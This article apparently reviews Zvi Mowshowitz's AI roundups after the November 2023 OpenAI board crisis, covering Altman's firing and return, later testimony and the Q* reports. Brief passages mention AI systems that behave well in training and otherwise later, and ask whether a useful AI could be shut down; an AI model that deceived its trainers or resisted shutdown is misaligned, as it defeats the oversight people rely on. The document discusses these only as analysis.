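# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups after the OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

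## The roundups and the five days they followed

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes a long numbered post on artificial intelligence (AI) news every week. Two of these, AI #39 of 23 November 2023 and AI #40 of 30 November 2023, came out just after a crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days had agreed to take him back. Mowshowitz wrote both issues quickly, while the directors' reasons were still largely unknown, and he had strong views about the stakes. He also made judgements specific enough to check three years later.

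### The writer, the format and the readers

Mowshowitz studied mathematics at Columbia University and first became known as a professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, entering its Hall of Fame in 2007. He later worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and ran MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose group of people interested in reasoning well under uncertainty, many of whom write on the forum LessWrong. Some readers found his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, through his posts on COVID-19, before AI became its main subject.

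The roundups use mostly the same headings each week. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects everyday uses of systems such as ChatGPT, and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" collects their failures. "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" covers fakes and scams, and "They Took Our Jobs" covers employment. Job openings, new products, regulation and interviews worth hearing follow. Research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and the question of whether AI might kill everyone come near the end. Under each heading, Mowshowitz lists short items, typically a link or a quoted tweet with his comment, which may be one dismissive line or several paragraphs. When a story is too big for the usual headings, he adds new ones for that week.

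Mowshowitz posts the roundups on Substack and WordPress, and they also appear on LessWrong, all free to read. In his blog's current description, he says that he writes for speed, so he often corrects posts after publication, and that he cannot check every fact. He tries to signal how much he trusts each item's sourcing. A rumour in a roundup is therefore good evidence that people were repeating it that week, but much weaker evidence that it was true.

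The series has kept its pace. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) appeared on 5 November 2026, exactly 154 weeks after *AI #39*, with many of the same headings.

Interviewers who follow AI closely treat Mowshowitz as a leading chronicler of it. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, a podcast episode from July 2023, called his blog "influential" and put his output at more than 10,000 words a week. Some months after the crisis, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* said he had spent "as much time as literally anyone in the world" tracking the AI boom. Hosts tend to flatter their guests, but there is a smaller sign of his reach in AI #39 itself, which linked to a notice by Dave Orr, who was hiring for an alignment team at Google DeepMind. According to comments under the post on LessWrong, Orr had not realised that his notice was being passed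 around. After a batch of inquiries, he edited it to explain that DeepMind already had a team in London and that he was helping to set up its US branch.

80,000 Hours gives career advice and grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. EA donors have funded much of the work on AI risk. Mowshowitz shares the movement's concern with existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future), but he wrote in AI #40 that he had never been a member. He told 80,000 Hours that its advice was badly wrong on one point. He thought nobody who takes existential risk seriously should help OpenAI or DeepMind build more capable systems in order to gain experience or influence, although a job in genuine safety research there could be reasonable. He called this a moderate position.

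Mowshowitz does not oppose the technology itself, and wrote in AI #39 that never building advanced AI would be a great tragedy, though a smaller one than everyone dying. In the roundups he regularly argues against supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose online movement that wants technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible.

Mowshowitz's habit of betting on disputed claims also shapes the format. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a claim proves true, so a share priced at 36 per cent of its payout implies a 36 per cent chance. When *The Economist* reported in November 2023 that some experts thought the United Arab Emirates might be the third most important country for AI, he opened a market on which country would hold that place at the start of 2028. As he finished AI #40, traders gave Britain 36 per cent and the Emirates 5. These estimates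 can be no better than the traders' information, but the market gives a vague claim a probability and a date.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

The directors could dismiss Altman because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board could hire and fire the chief executive. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. That mission came before any duty to shareholders. Neither investors nor staff could vote the directors out, because the directors chose their own successors.

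The board had six members that November. Altman held one seat, and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman, held another. The other four, here called the old board, were the majority that acted: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

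The board dismissed Altman on the afternoon of Friday 17 November, on a video call that excluded Brockman. Mowshowitz put the time at 3:28 Eastern in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* and noted that few people knew in advance. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had learned of it the night before because the directors wanted her as interim chief executive. The board gave Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, one minute's warning.

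In its public statement, the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Later accounts sometimes changed the wording. The *Columbia Journalism Review* quoted the charge as "less than candid" in *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). The original wording matters because it alleges a pattern of conduct.

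Brockman lost the chairmanship in the same announcement. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog post from that day, quoted the statement that he would stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours. The post speculated that something "really bad" must be behind such an abrupt move, a natural inference that the directors neither confirmed nor corrected.

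Altman's supporters gave the directors until 5 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday to resign, and then until the same time on Sunday, but the directors missed both deadlines. On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices at the invitation of Murati and other executives and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's pass. Newspapers reported that the directors had agreed in principle to go, but that talks had stalled over who would replace them and whether they would have to issue a statement clearing Altman. That night Bloomberg reported that Murati meant to rehire Altman and Brockman. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear had run the streaming service Twitch and had spoken in favour of slowing AI development.

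At 2:53 on Monday morning, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. About five hours later, Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Employees then signed a petition telling the old board that its conduct showed it was not competent to oversee OpenAI, and that despite many requests it had never put evidence for its allegations in writing. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for every employee, unless the board appointed two new lead independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and all its current members resigned. On Monday, 505 of about 770 employees had signed. The count soon rose to around 650 and eventually passed 700. Murati's name was first on the list, and Sutskever, one of the four directors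 the signers wanted to resign, was twelfth. Besides their loyalty, the signers had money at stake, since OpenAI had been a few weeks from completing a share sale that valued it at $86 billion.

The petition showed the limit of the nonprofit's control. The directors had the legal right to choose who ran OpenAI, but Microsoft's offer meant that almost all the staff might soon leave. Overnight on 21–22 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, with a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on from the old board. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, written ten days after the firing, described the visible result as "a barely modified status quo", but noted that the new board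 and a promised investigation could threaten Altman.

### Five posts in two weeks

AI #38 appeared just before the firing. It covered the start of work on GPT-5, a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, and the danger that negotiations over the European Union's AI Act would collapse. Mowshowitz wrote that the last few days had been calmer, and he hoped this would continue so he could get on with a post about the Jones Act, an American shipping law he wants repealed.

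Mowshowitz next published *Facts from a Weekend*, on Monday 20 November, while the outcome was still open. It mostly lists events in order, and he said in it that he would compile the key facts and leave interpretation for later. He gave his interpretation on 22 November, hours after the agreement, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023), which explains the firing as one move in a long fight over who would control the company. AI #39 came out the next day, Thanksgiving in the United States, and AI #40 a week after that.

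The separate posts reconstruct what happened, and the two roundups collect what people were saying about it. AI #39 refers readers to both posts for the details before covering reactions, rumours and what the new board might do. AI #40 introduces its items on Altman as reactions that had no place in the summary of events. Mowshowitz made a similar division in March 2024, when he named *The Battle of the Board* as the main statement of his view and listed *Facts from a Weekend* and a further post, *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, as sources of other information.

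He did not keep strictly to the division. *Facts from a Weekend* already calls the removal "massively botched", and AI #39 includes a one-paragraph history of the affair and a sketch of how the old board might have won. The date of a post is more useful than its type for checking his judgements. On the Monday, he wrote before anyone knew that Altman would return. By the Thursday, he knew the names of the new directors but very little about what they would do.

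OpenAI takes up less of the two roundups than a reader of the week's headlines might expect. Four consecutive sections near the top of AI #39, out of 21 headed sections, deal with the company: one on reports of a research project called Q*, one on the crisis itself, one on what Altman could now do for safety if he chose, and a short one on whether anybody would dare switch off a useful AI system after seeing the pressure that followed the removal of one executive. The audio section also includes a talk Altman had given in Cambridge on 1 November and a podcast interview with Sutskever.

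The rest covers an ordinary week's news. Anthropic, a rival developer, had released Claude 2.1, which could take in 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once. Researchers had published GPQA, a test of 448 science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team, and Microsoft planned to spend more than $50 billion on data centres. Mowshowitz warned of telephone scams in which a faked voice asks for bail money. He followed the attempt by France, Germany and Italy to keep binding rules for the most general AI models out of the AI Act, and he devoted a section to rejecting the charge that licensing such models would be totalitarian. He also worked through a dispute about whether AI systems will learn to look well behaved in training and then act otherwise.

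By AI #40, OpenAI's share had shrunk to two of about twenty-five sections, one on Q* and one on Altman's record on safety. The other news included fake authors at *Sports Illustrated*, a $10 million prize for an AI that could win the International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's prediction of 380,000 stable new crystals, and a DeepMind paper on training models from human preferences that Mowshowitz admitted he could not fully follow. Three consecutive sections in the middle of the issue covered the argument that had spread from the crisis at OpenAI: one on the hostility to effective altruism, one on effective accelerationism, and one on an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who was looking for common ground between the two sides.

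## AI #39: what Altman's return had and had not settled

In AI #39, Mowshowitz disagreed with the loudest voices on Twitter, who were calling Altman's return as chief executive a total victory for him. Altman had his job back, but the three members of the new board still had to choose the other directors, and nobody could say whether the full board would be able to overrule him. Mowshowitz based this reading on his explanation of the firing in *The Battle of the Board*.

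### Why the board fired Altman

In Mowshowitz's account, Altman could rely on two of the board's six votes, his own and Brockman's. In October 2023, Toner and two co-authors had published *Decoding Intentions*, an academic paper on how outsiders can judge whether companies and governments mean what they promise about AI. They wrote that Anthropic had given up more to prove its commitment to safety than OpenAI had, and that ChatGPT had set off a race. According to the *New York Times*, Altman emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company. Senior staff, including Sutskever, later discussed whether she should leave the board.

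Mowshowitz inferred that Altman was using the paper to get rid of Toner and would then have reshaped the rest of the board. Sutskever's willingness to vote against Altman gave the old board a four-to-two majority, and it acted while it had the votes. Mowshowitz admitted that no outsider knew the directors' motives, yet he stated in a heading that Altman had started the fight. A commenter on LessWrong objected that even the people involved might not know who had started it.

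AI #39 also recommended an account by Nathan Labenz, host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, who had been on the "red team" for GPT-4, the people who try to make a model misbehave before its release. Labenz thought OpenAI's staff were so used to worrying about their models' flaws that they had not noticed how good this one was. He found the testing unguided and most participants barely engaged. In Mowshowitz's summary, the directors had no access to GPT-4 for months, and when Labenz went to the board, attacks on his character served to silence him. If so, the directors were supervising a product they had not used and depended on management to tell them about it, which is why the story bore on the charge that Altman was not candid with them. However, this is one tester's account, and it does not establish who kept GPT-4 from the board or why.

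Stronger evidence about Toner came two weeks later in a *New Yorker* article by Charles Duhigg. A person familiar with the board's discussions told him that Altman had approached directors one at a time about replacing her. When they compared notes, some felt he had falsely told other directors that they supported removing her. A person familiar with Altman's side said he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz called this a very good reason to fire a chief executive and "a secondhand confession". That goes too far, since Altman had conceded only clumsiness, and the accusation that he lied still came from an unnamed source.

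In 2025 Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* named the people involved, reporting that Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, though McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz, in his reassessment *OpenAI #12*, thought this lie alone required Altman's dismissal. Hagey also reported that Altman had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its launch, and that he had claimed a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when Toner found that it had approved only one. These details fit Labenz's picture of a badly informed board.

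Sutskever's deposition in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, which Mowshowitz discussed in November 2025, supports one part of the original explanation and undermines another. Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman in a memo of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but most of the board was friendly to Altman until several directors left. Mowshowitz was therefore right that the old board used a majority it had only recently acquired. But Sutskever had wanted to remove Altman many months before Toner's paper appeared, so the move against her cannot have started the conflict, though it may help explain why the other directors agreed to remove him.

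Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose to make money, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever approached her (Robertson and Lopatto, The Verge, 2026). She said no single act had led to it and described a pattern of problems with honesty. She had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) singled out this exchange as the most striking in her testimony.

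SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying". According to The Mendocino Voice, when Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused Altman of deceiving them, he answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. Four sworn accounts are much better evidence than the anonymous quotations of 2023, but they are not independent. Three of the witnesses had voted to dismiss Altman, and the fourth, Murati, had supplied many of the screenshots behind Sutskever's complaints.

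KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission, and the court did not have to rule on whether the old board had been right to fire Altman.

The law firm WilmerHale had come closer to answering that question in a review for a committee of the new board, finished in March 2024. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that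 Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

A board may be free to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so WilmerHale's finding is compatible with Mowshowitz's view in 2023 that the directors had good reason to act. It conflicts with his later, stronger argument in *OpenAI #12* that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what had happened. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk was paying $1,500 an hour, made a similar argument at the trial. On the facts alleged by Musk's lawyers, he thought it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. OpenAI had its own interest in the review, and OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that the company released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the separate accusations.

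### Could the old board have won?

Mowshowitz denied in AI #39 that Altman's return had been inevitable. He bet that things would have gone "considerably differently" if the directors had waited to fire Altman until employees had finished selling their shares, and had made their case publicly and added credible new members, such as Taylor, Summers, Shear and Murati, when they fired him.

Each change would have weakened a source of Altman's support. Employees had complained that the board gave no evidence, so an explanation might have won some of them over. Well-known directors would have reassured investors. After the share sale, staff would have had less money depending on a quick settlement. But Microsoft's job offers and many employees' loyalty to Altman would have remained.

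Waiting was also riskier than Mowshowitz acknowledged. By his own account, the directors had a majority only because of Sutskever, who changed sides within three days of the firing. AI #39 relayed a Reddit user's theory that they had to act before he changed his mind, though Mowshowitz noted that the user had no private knowledge. If they had so little time, the directors might have lost their majority by waiting several weeks for the share sale.

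He had a better case on the board's silence. Even Shear could not get a full explanation from the directors who had appointed him. On 22 November Mowshowitz suggested that they kept quiet because they had no single damning example, and the public would have judged a list of ten by the weakest. Hagey later reported another reason, which was that much of the evidence came from Murati and the directors were largely trying to protect her. They did not tell even Murati why they had fired Altman, although they were asking her to run the company, and she then turned against them.

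A fuller public statement would therefore have exposed Murati, or required her and Sutskever to defend the decision openly. In November 2025 Mowshowitz blamed both of them for refusing to explain themselves to the staff and for losing their nerve. He still wrote that the firing "would have worked" with candour from the start and competent execution, and that Murati could have become chief executive. Earlier, in *The Battle of the Board*, he had said we would never know whether it would have worked. The later evidence shows that the directors had a case to make, but it does not show that 700 employees would have accepted it.

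The haste is harder to defend. WilmerHale found that the old board had shortened its timetable, given key stakeholders no advance notice, and acted without making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. It had not expected to destabilise the company. Readers on LessWrong had made some of these points within days. Mowshowitz had written that the directors could either fire Altman or watch him finish taking control. One commenter replied that a four-to-two majority had many other choices, such as appointing sympathetic directors, removing Brockman from the board, taking away Altman's seat but keeping him as chief executive, or publicly backing Toner and demanding a safety plan. Another thought the board should have called all six directors together and heard Altman before voting.

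Others answered that none of this would have stopped a chief executive determined to control the board, and that the majority was too fragile to last. That is a fair objection to leaving Altman in place for long, but a much weaker one to filling the empty seats first, because new allies would have made the directors less dependent on Sutskever. Mowshowitz's own counterfactual included new directors, so he and his critics were closer on this point than they seemed in the exchange.

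### Who would switch off a useful AI?

In the section "You Thought This Week Was Tough", Mowshowitz drew a lesson from the crisis about shutting down AI systems. As outsiders understood it, Sutskever had tried to slow AI development by removing a reckless chief executive from an organisation dedicated to safety. Pressure came from all sides, although nobody had tried to turn off any existing system. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would "even dare try" to switch off an AI that people liked, or that the economy depended on, if it could and should be done.

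A shutdown would probably meet more resistance than a firing in one respect, because it would take something away from users as well as from staff and investors. But Mowshowitz bet in AI #39 that a well-explained firing might have succeeded. If he was right, we can infer little from the failure of an unexplained firing about a shutdown whose reasons are public. OpenAI's employees could also have followed Altman to Microsoft and carried on with their work, whereas a plainly dangerous system would threaten them too, and Microsoft would have less reason to take it in.

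The argument is stronger when the danger is real but hard to prove. The directors had many small pieces of evidence, some of them second-hand, and could not make a public case from them before their opponents organised. Early evidence that an AI system is dangerous may be similar. Engineers might disagree about what a test result means, while everyone would immediately see what they would lose by switching the system off. A justified shutdown could then seem as arbitrary to the staff as Altman's removal did.

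AI #39 also quoted Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, on a remark by Toner that shutting OpenAI down might be consistent with its mission. Bensinger asked what employees would do in a more dangerous future if every one of them already thought that idea was crazy. Mowshowitz read Toner as saying only that it might be better for the company to end than to survive under Altman's unchecked control. The staff's reaction is therefore limited evidence about how they would treat a specific warning from their own engineers.

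In a podcast interview that came up at the OpenAI trial, Altman conceded that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, raised the same question when Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, asking who there could say no when commercial pressure and safety conflict. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. In a crisis, the trust's right may prove as weak as the old OpenAI board's power to fire Altman.

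### What Altman could do with his position

AI #39 also expressed the hope, which Mowshowitz called very much an underdog, that Altman would commit seriously to safety. Under the heading "Altman Could Step Up" he compared Altman to Richard Nixon, whose record as an anti-communist let him open relations with China without looking weak. Altman now had a loyal staff, investors who trusted him and a large lead over other developers, and nobody could accuse him of failing to release products. He could therefore make serious safety commitments voluntarily, even ones that required sacrifices, without endangering his power.

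Mowshowitz thought it was hard to tell whether this would happen, because someone who gathers power to do good takes the same early steps as someone who simply wants power. He explicitly compared the problem to AI alignment, where a capable system may seek power whatever its goals, and people may learn only at the end whether those goals were compatible with theirs.

A week later, in AI #40, Mowshowitz reported an argument by Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, that Altman had already been good for safety. Achiam's reason was that ChatGPT and the API (which lets other developers use OpenAI's models) had drawn the world's attention to AI and made a public discussion possible. Mowshowitz accepted this benefit but weighed it against the financial pressure and rush of investment that followed, some of which might otherwise have come later. He thought Altman was far better on safety than a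 typical Silicon Valley chief executive, but also more effective at speeding AI up.

Achiam and Mowshowitz disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT, which neither could observe. Achiam's argument holds only if the public debate depended on ChatGPT's release, and Mowshowitz's only if the race did. A rival might have started both with a similar product a few months later, in which case Altman deserves less credit for the debate and less blame for the race.

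Mowshowitz gave some mixed evidence on Altman's sincerity in the same issue. Altman's written testimony to Congress had left out the risk of extinction, though he had written well about it elsewhere. He had also talked three times with Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, and had initiated two of those conversations.

By 2025 Mowshowitz thought the hope had failed. He wrote in *OpenAI #12* that most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers had left and that Altman had stopped mentioning the gravest risks in public. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, said at the trial that the company had become more commercial and had disbanded both her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping much more capable AI under human control. Mowshowitz still credited OpenAI with releasing its models more responsibly than many rivals,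 though less responsibly than Anthropic.

Achiam, by then head of mission alignment, defended Altman again that November as "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam did not always defend the company, and had recently criticised some of its legal tactics in public. Mowshowitz replied that he still preferred Altman to a generic replacement, but that the testimony showed a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even compared with similar executives.

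### The board that followed

In AI #39, Mowshowitz mainly argued that the outcome depended on who joined the board. He expected nine members, with Microsoft getting at least an observer and Altman presumably returning in time. The new board might care enough about safety to resist Altman when it mattered, it might be under his control, or it might be a conventional group of chief executives who put investors first. He saw the talk of Altman's total victory as partly an attempt to make it come true, since people tend to have power when others believe they have it.

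The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson was more definite. AI #39 reported her view that the new board would be traditional, with members who looked like "safe hands" to investors. Mowshowitz had some reason to wait, because D'Angelo had already voted once to fire Altman and the agreement included an independent investigation.

The first appointments supported Olson's view. In March 2024, as WilmerHale finished its review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The new directors had experience of large organisations and regulation. Campbell testified that she had worried that they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. A year later Mowshowitz wrote that Altman effectively controlled OpenAI, and that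 his assurances that the board could fire him meant very little in practice.

The nonprofit still formally controls OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), an opinion piece by a critic of the change, says the Foundation can keep control of the company's board through a special class of share even if it sells its 26 per cent stake. The Foundation's holdings in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The nonprofit therefore has a large financial interest in the success of the business it is supposed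 to restrain.

Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. In July 2026 the heads of Nubank, a digital bank, and BNY, a large American bank, joined both boards as the company considered a stock market listing, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Olson might have predicted these choices.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 was different. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reported that he had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also joined the Foundation's safety committee, which has the final say on releasing new models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as a director of both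 the company and the nonprofit, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he sits on the nonprofit's board and is a non-voting observer at the company.

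## The Q* reports and what Q* turned out to be

On the evening of 22 November 2023, the day before AI #39 came out, a new explanation for the firing appeared that had little to do with who controlled the board. According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), several OpenAI researchers had written to the directors before Altman's dismissal about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The story connected the letter with a project called Q*, pronounced "Q star".

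The story contains three claims: OpenAI had a project called Q*, researchers wrote to the board about a discovery, and their letter helped cause Sam Altman's firing. Each needs its own evidence, because the project could be real even if nobody wrote a letter, and the directors could have received a letter but fired Altman for other reasons.

### What Reuters and The Information reported

Reuters relied on two unnamed people. Its reporters had not seen the letter, the supposed authors did not respond, and the sources did not say what danger it described. One source said that the new model, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems. It performed only at the level of grade-school pupils, but the results made researchers very optimistic about its future. Reuters could not verify these claims. Even in the sources' account, the letter was one item in a longer list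 of the board's grievances.

A language model that could do school arithmetic might cause alarm, even though a pocket calculator does it perfectly, because the model would seem to be reasoning. Reuters explained that language models write by predicting the next word, so their answers to the same question can vary widely, whereas a mathematical problem has a single right answer. A model that could find that answer might later be useful in scientific research.

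The Information published its own report the same evening, on a model that could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. The Information also reported, in a passage quoted by Platformer, that some staff worried OpenAI lacked the safeguards to sell such advanced models. It later called its article "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters's.

The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, suggested he might have meant Q*. The timing fits, but Altman did not name a project.

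Reuters soon weakened its story. In an early version, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV still carries, Reuters called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" and reported that Murati told employees the letter "precipitated the board's actions". In a later version, Reuters called them "a key development ahead of" the ouster and reported only that Murati had told employees the board received a letter. Reuters also added a correction from OpenAI, whose spokesperson said Murati had told staff what the media were about to report without commenting on its accuracy. By 24 November, Reuters had changed its wording from researchers "sent" the board a letter to researchers "wrote" one. Some copies still have "precipitated by" in their web addresses, but in its current headline Reuters says only that researchers warned the board.

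After these changes, the story still placed the letter before the firing but no longer stated outright that the letter caused it. Murati's message is weak evidence that a letter even existed, because she sent it after Reuters had contacted OpenAI. An employee could easily have mistaken her description of the coming story for confirmation of it.

### Did the board receive a letter?

A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the directors never received such a letter and that advances in OpenAI's research played no part in the firing (*A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI has caused a stir*, 2023). The Verge also wrote that OpenAI's spokesperson had "refuted" the claim about Murati. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the spokesperson did not deny in the statement that there was a letter. *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'*, a blog post about the conflicting reports,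 noted that The Verge had one source for its denial and Reuters had two for its claim.

More denials followed. Platformer reported that the board never received any letter about Q*, or a separate letter, posted by Elon Musk, accusing Altman and Brockman of deceit. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger that no letter had arrived and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one (*OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough*, 2023).

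The same people may have spoken to several of these outlets, so the sources' likely motives are more informative than their number. Employees and investors were demanding evidence for the firing, and a written warning from OpenAI's own researchers would have helped the directors justify it, so people close to the board had some reason to mention a letter if they had one. They also had a reason to play it down, since critics were accusing the directors of trying to stop progress. When she resigned, Toner wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

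An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions. This suggests that some researchers were worried, whether or not they wrote to the directors. The letter's existence is still disputed, but the claim that it helped cause the firing now has very little support. The directors' later testimony was about Altman's honesty, and WilmerHale's review ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause.

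### Mowshowitz waits for more information

In AI #39, Mowshowitz called the Reuters claim disputed. He wrote that the reported results were not frightening in themselves but could point to something frightening later, and that it made sense for OpenAI to work on this kind of algorithm. He also noted that Q* might matter even without a letter. If Altman had kept the results from the board, that could be part of what the board meant by "not consistently candid", though none of the reports said he had.

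Mowshowitz had opened a prediction market on whether the Reuters story was substantively true. It stood at 29 per cent, though he had promised to be somewhat lenient about details. Another market, on whether Q* was a significant advance in capabilities, stood at 40 per cent. The two figures are compatible, because Q* could be important even if Reuters was wrong about the letter. Mowshowitz said he would wait for more information.

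By AI #40, Mowshowitz had some evidence that Q* was real. Asked about it in an interview, Altman called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more. *The Decoder* took this as indirect confirmation, since Altman could have said the project was invented. Two people familiar with the project also told *The Atlantic* that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to mathematics, but they doubted that it was an alarming breakthrough.

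Meanwhile, the rumours had become wilder. An account called AI Breakfast passed on claims that someone had found the researchers' letter, and that it said Q* would break encryption and that OpenAI had tried to warn the National Security Agency. The cipher was AES-192, a version of a widely used encryption standard with a 192-bit key. Mowshowitz very much doubted the claim and bet a little against it on a prediction market, which then put the chance that OpenAI had cracked the cipher at 8 per cent. He concluded that Q* was a real project but had no important connection to the events at OpenAI, and admitted that he did not know why it was promising.

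### What the name suggested

OpenAI had published nothing about Q*, so outside researchers began with the name. The letter Q suggested Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to the rewards it receives. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as well as it can. After each action it corrects the estimate:

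Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new situation, and max Q(s′,a′) is the program's estimate for the best action available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α controls how far each new experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the program is solving an algebra problem and gets a reward only for a correct final answer. It writes a line that it currently values at 0 and gets no immediate reward, but the line leads to a position where it values the best next step at 1. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.45. Repeating this step would raise the estimate to 0.675, and further repeats would bring it close to 0.9. The line before this one then starts to gain value too, so credit for the right answer gradually spreads back to the early steps.

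In textbooks, Q* is the usual symbol for the correct values under the best possible play. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, acknowledged this reading but thought the star came from A*, a classic method for finding the shortest route to a goal. A* gives every partial route a score, *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the route's length so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance left, and it extends the route with the lowest score. If one route has length 2 so far and seems to be 5 from the goal, its score is 7. If another has length 4 but seems only 2 away, its score is 6, so A* extends that one, even though it is longer so far.

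A program applying this to mathematics would search among lines of reasoning instead of roads. Lambert (2023), in *The Q\* hypothesis*, called his first guess, that Q* combined Q-learning and A*, a "tin hat theory", but developed a more detailed guess from published research. In this version, a language model would write out a tree of possible reasoning steps, a second model would score each step, and OpenAI would use the scores to train the first model. Scoring tens of thousands of solutions with AI instead of people would explain the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters story. Lambert thought this would be powerful, but a much smaller leap than people believed.

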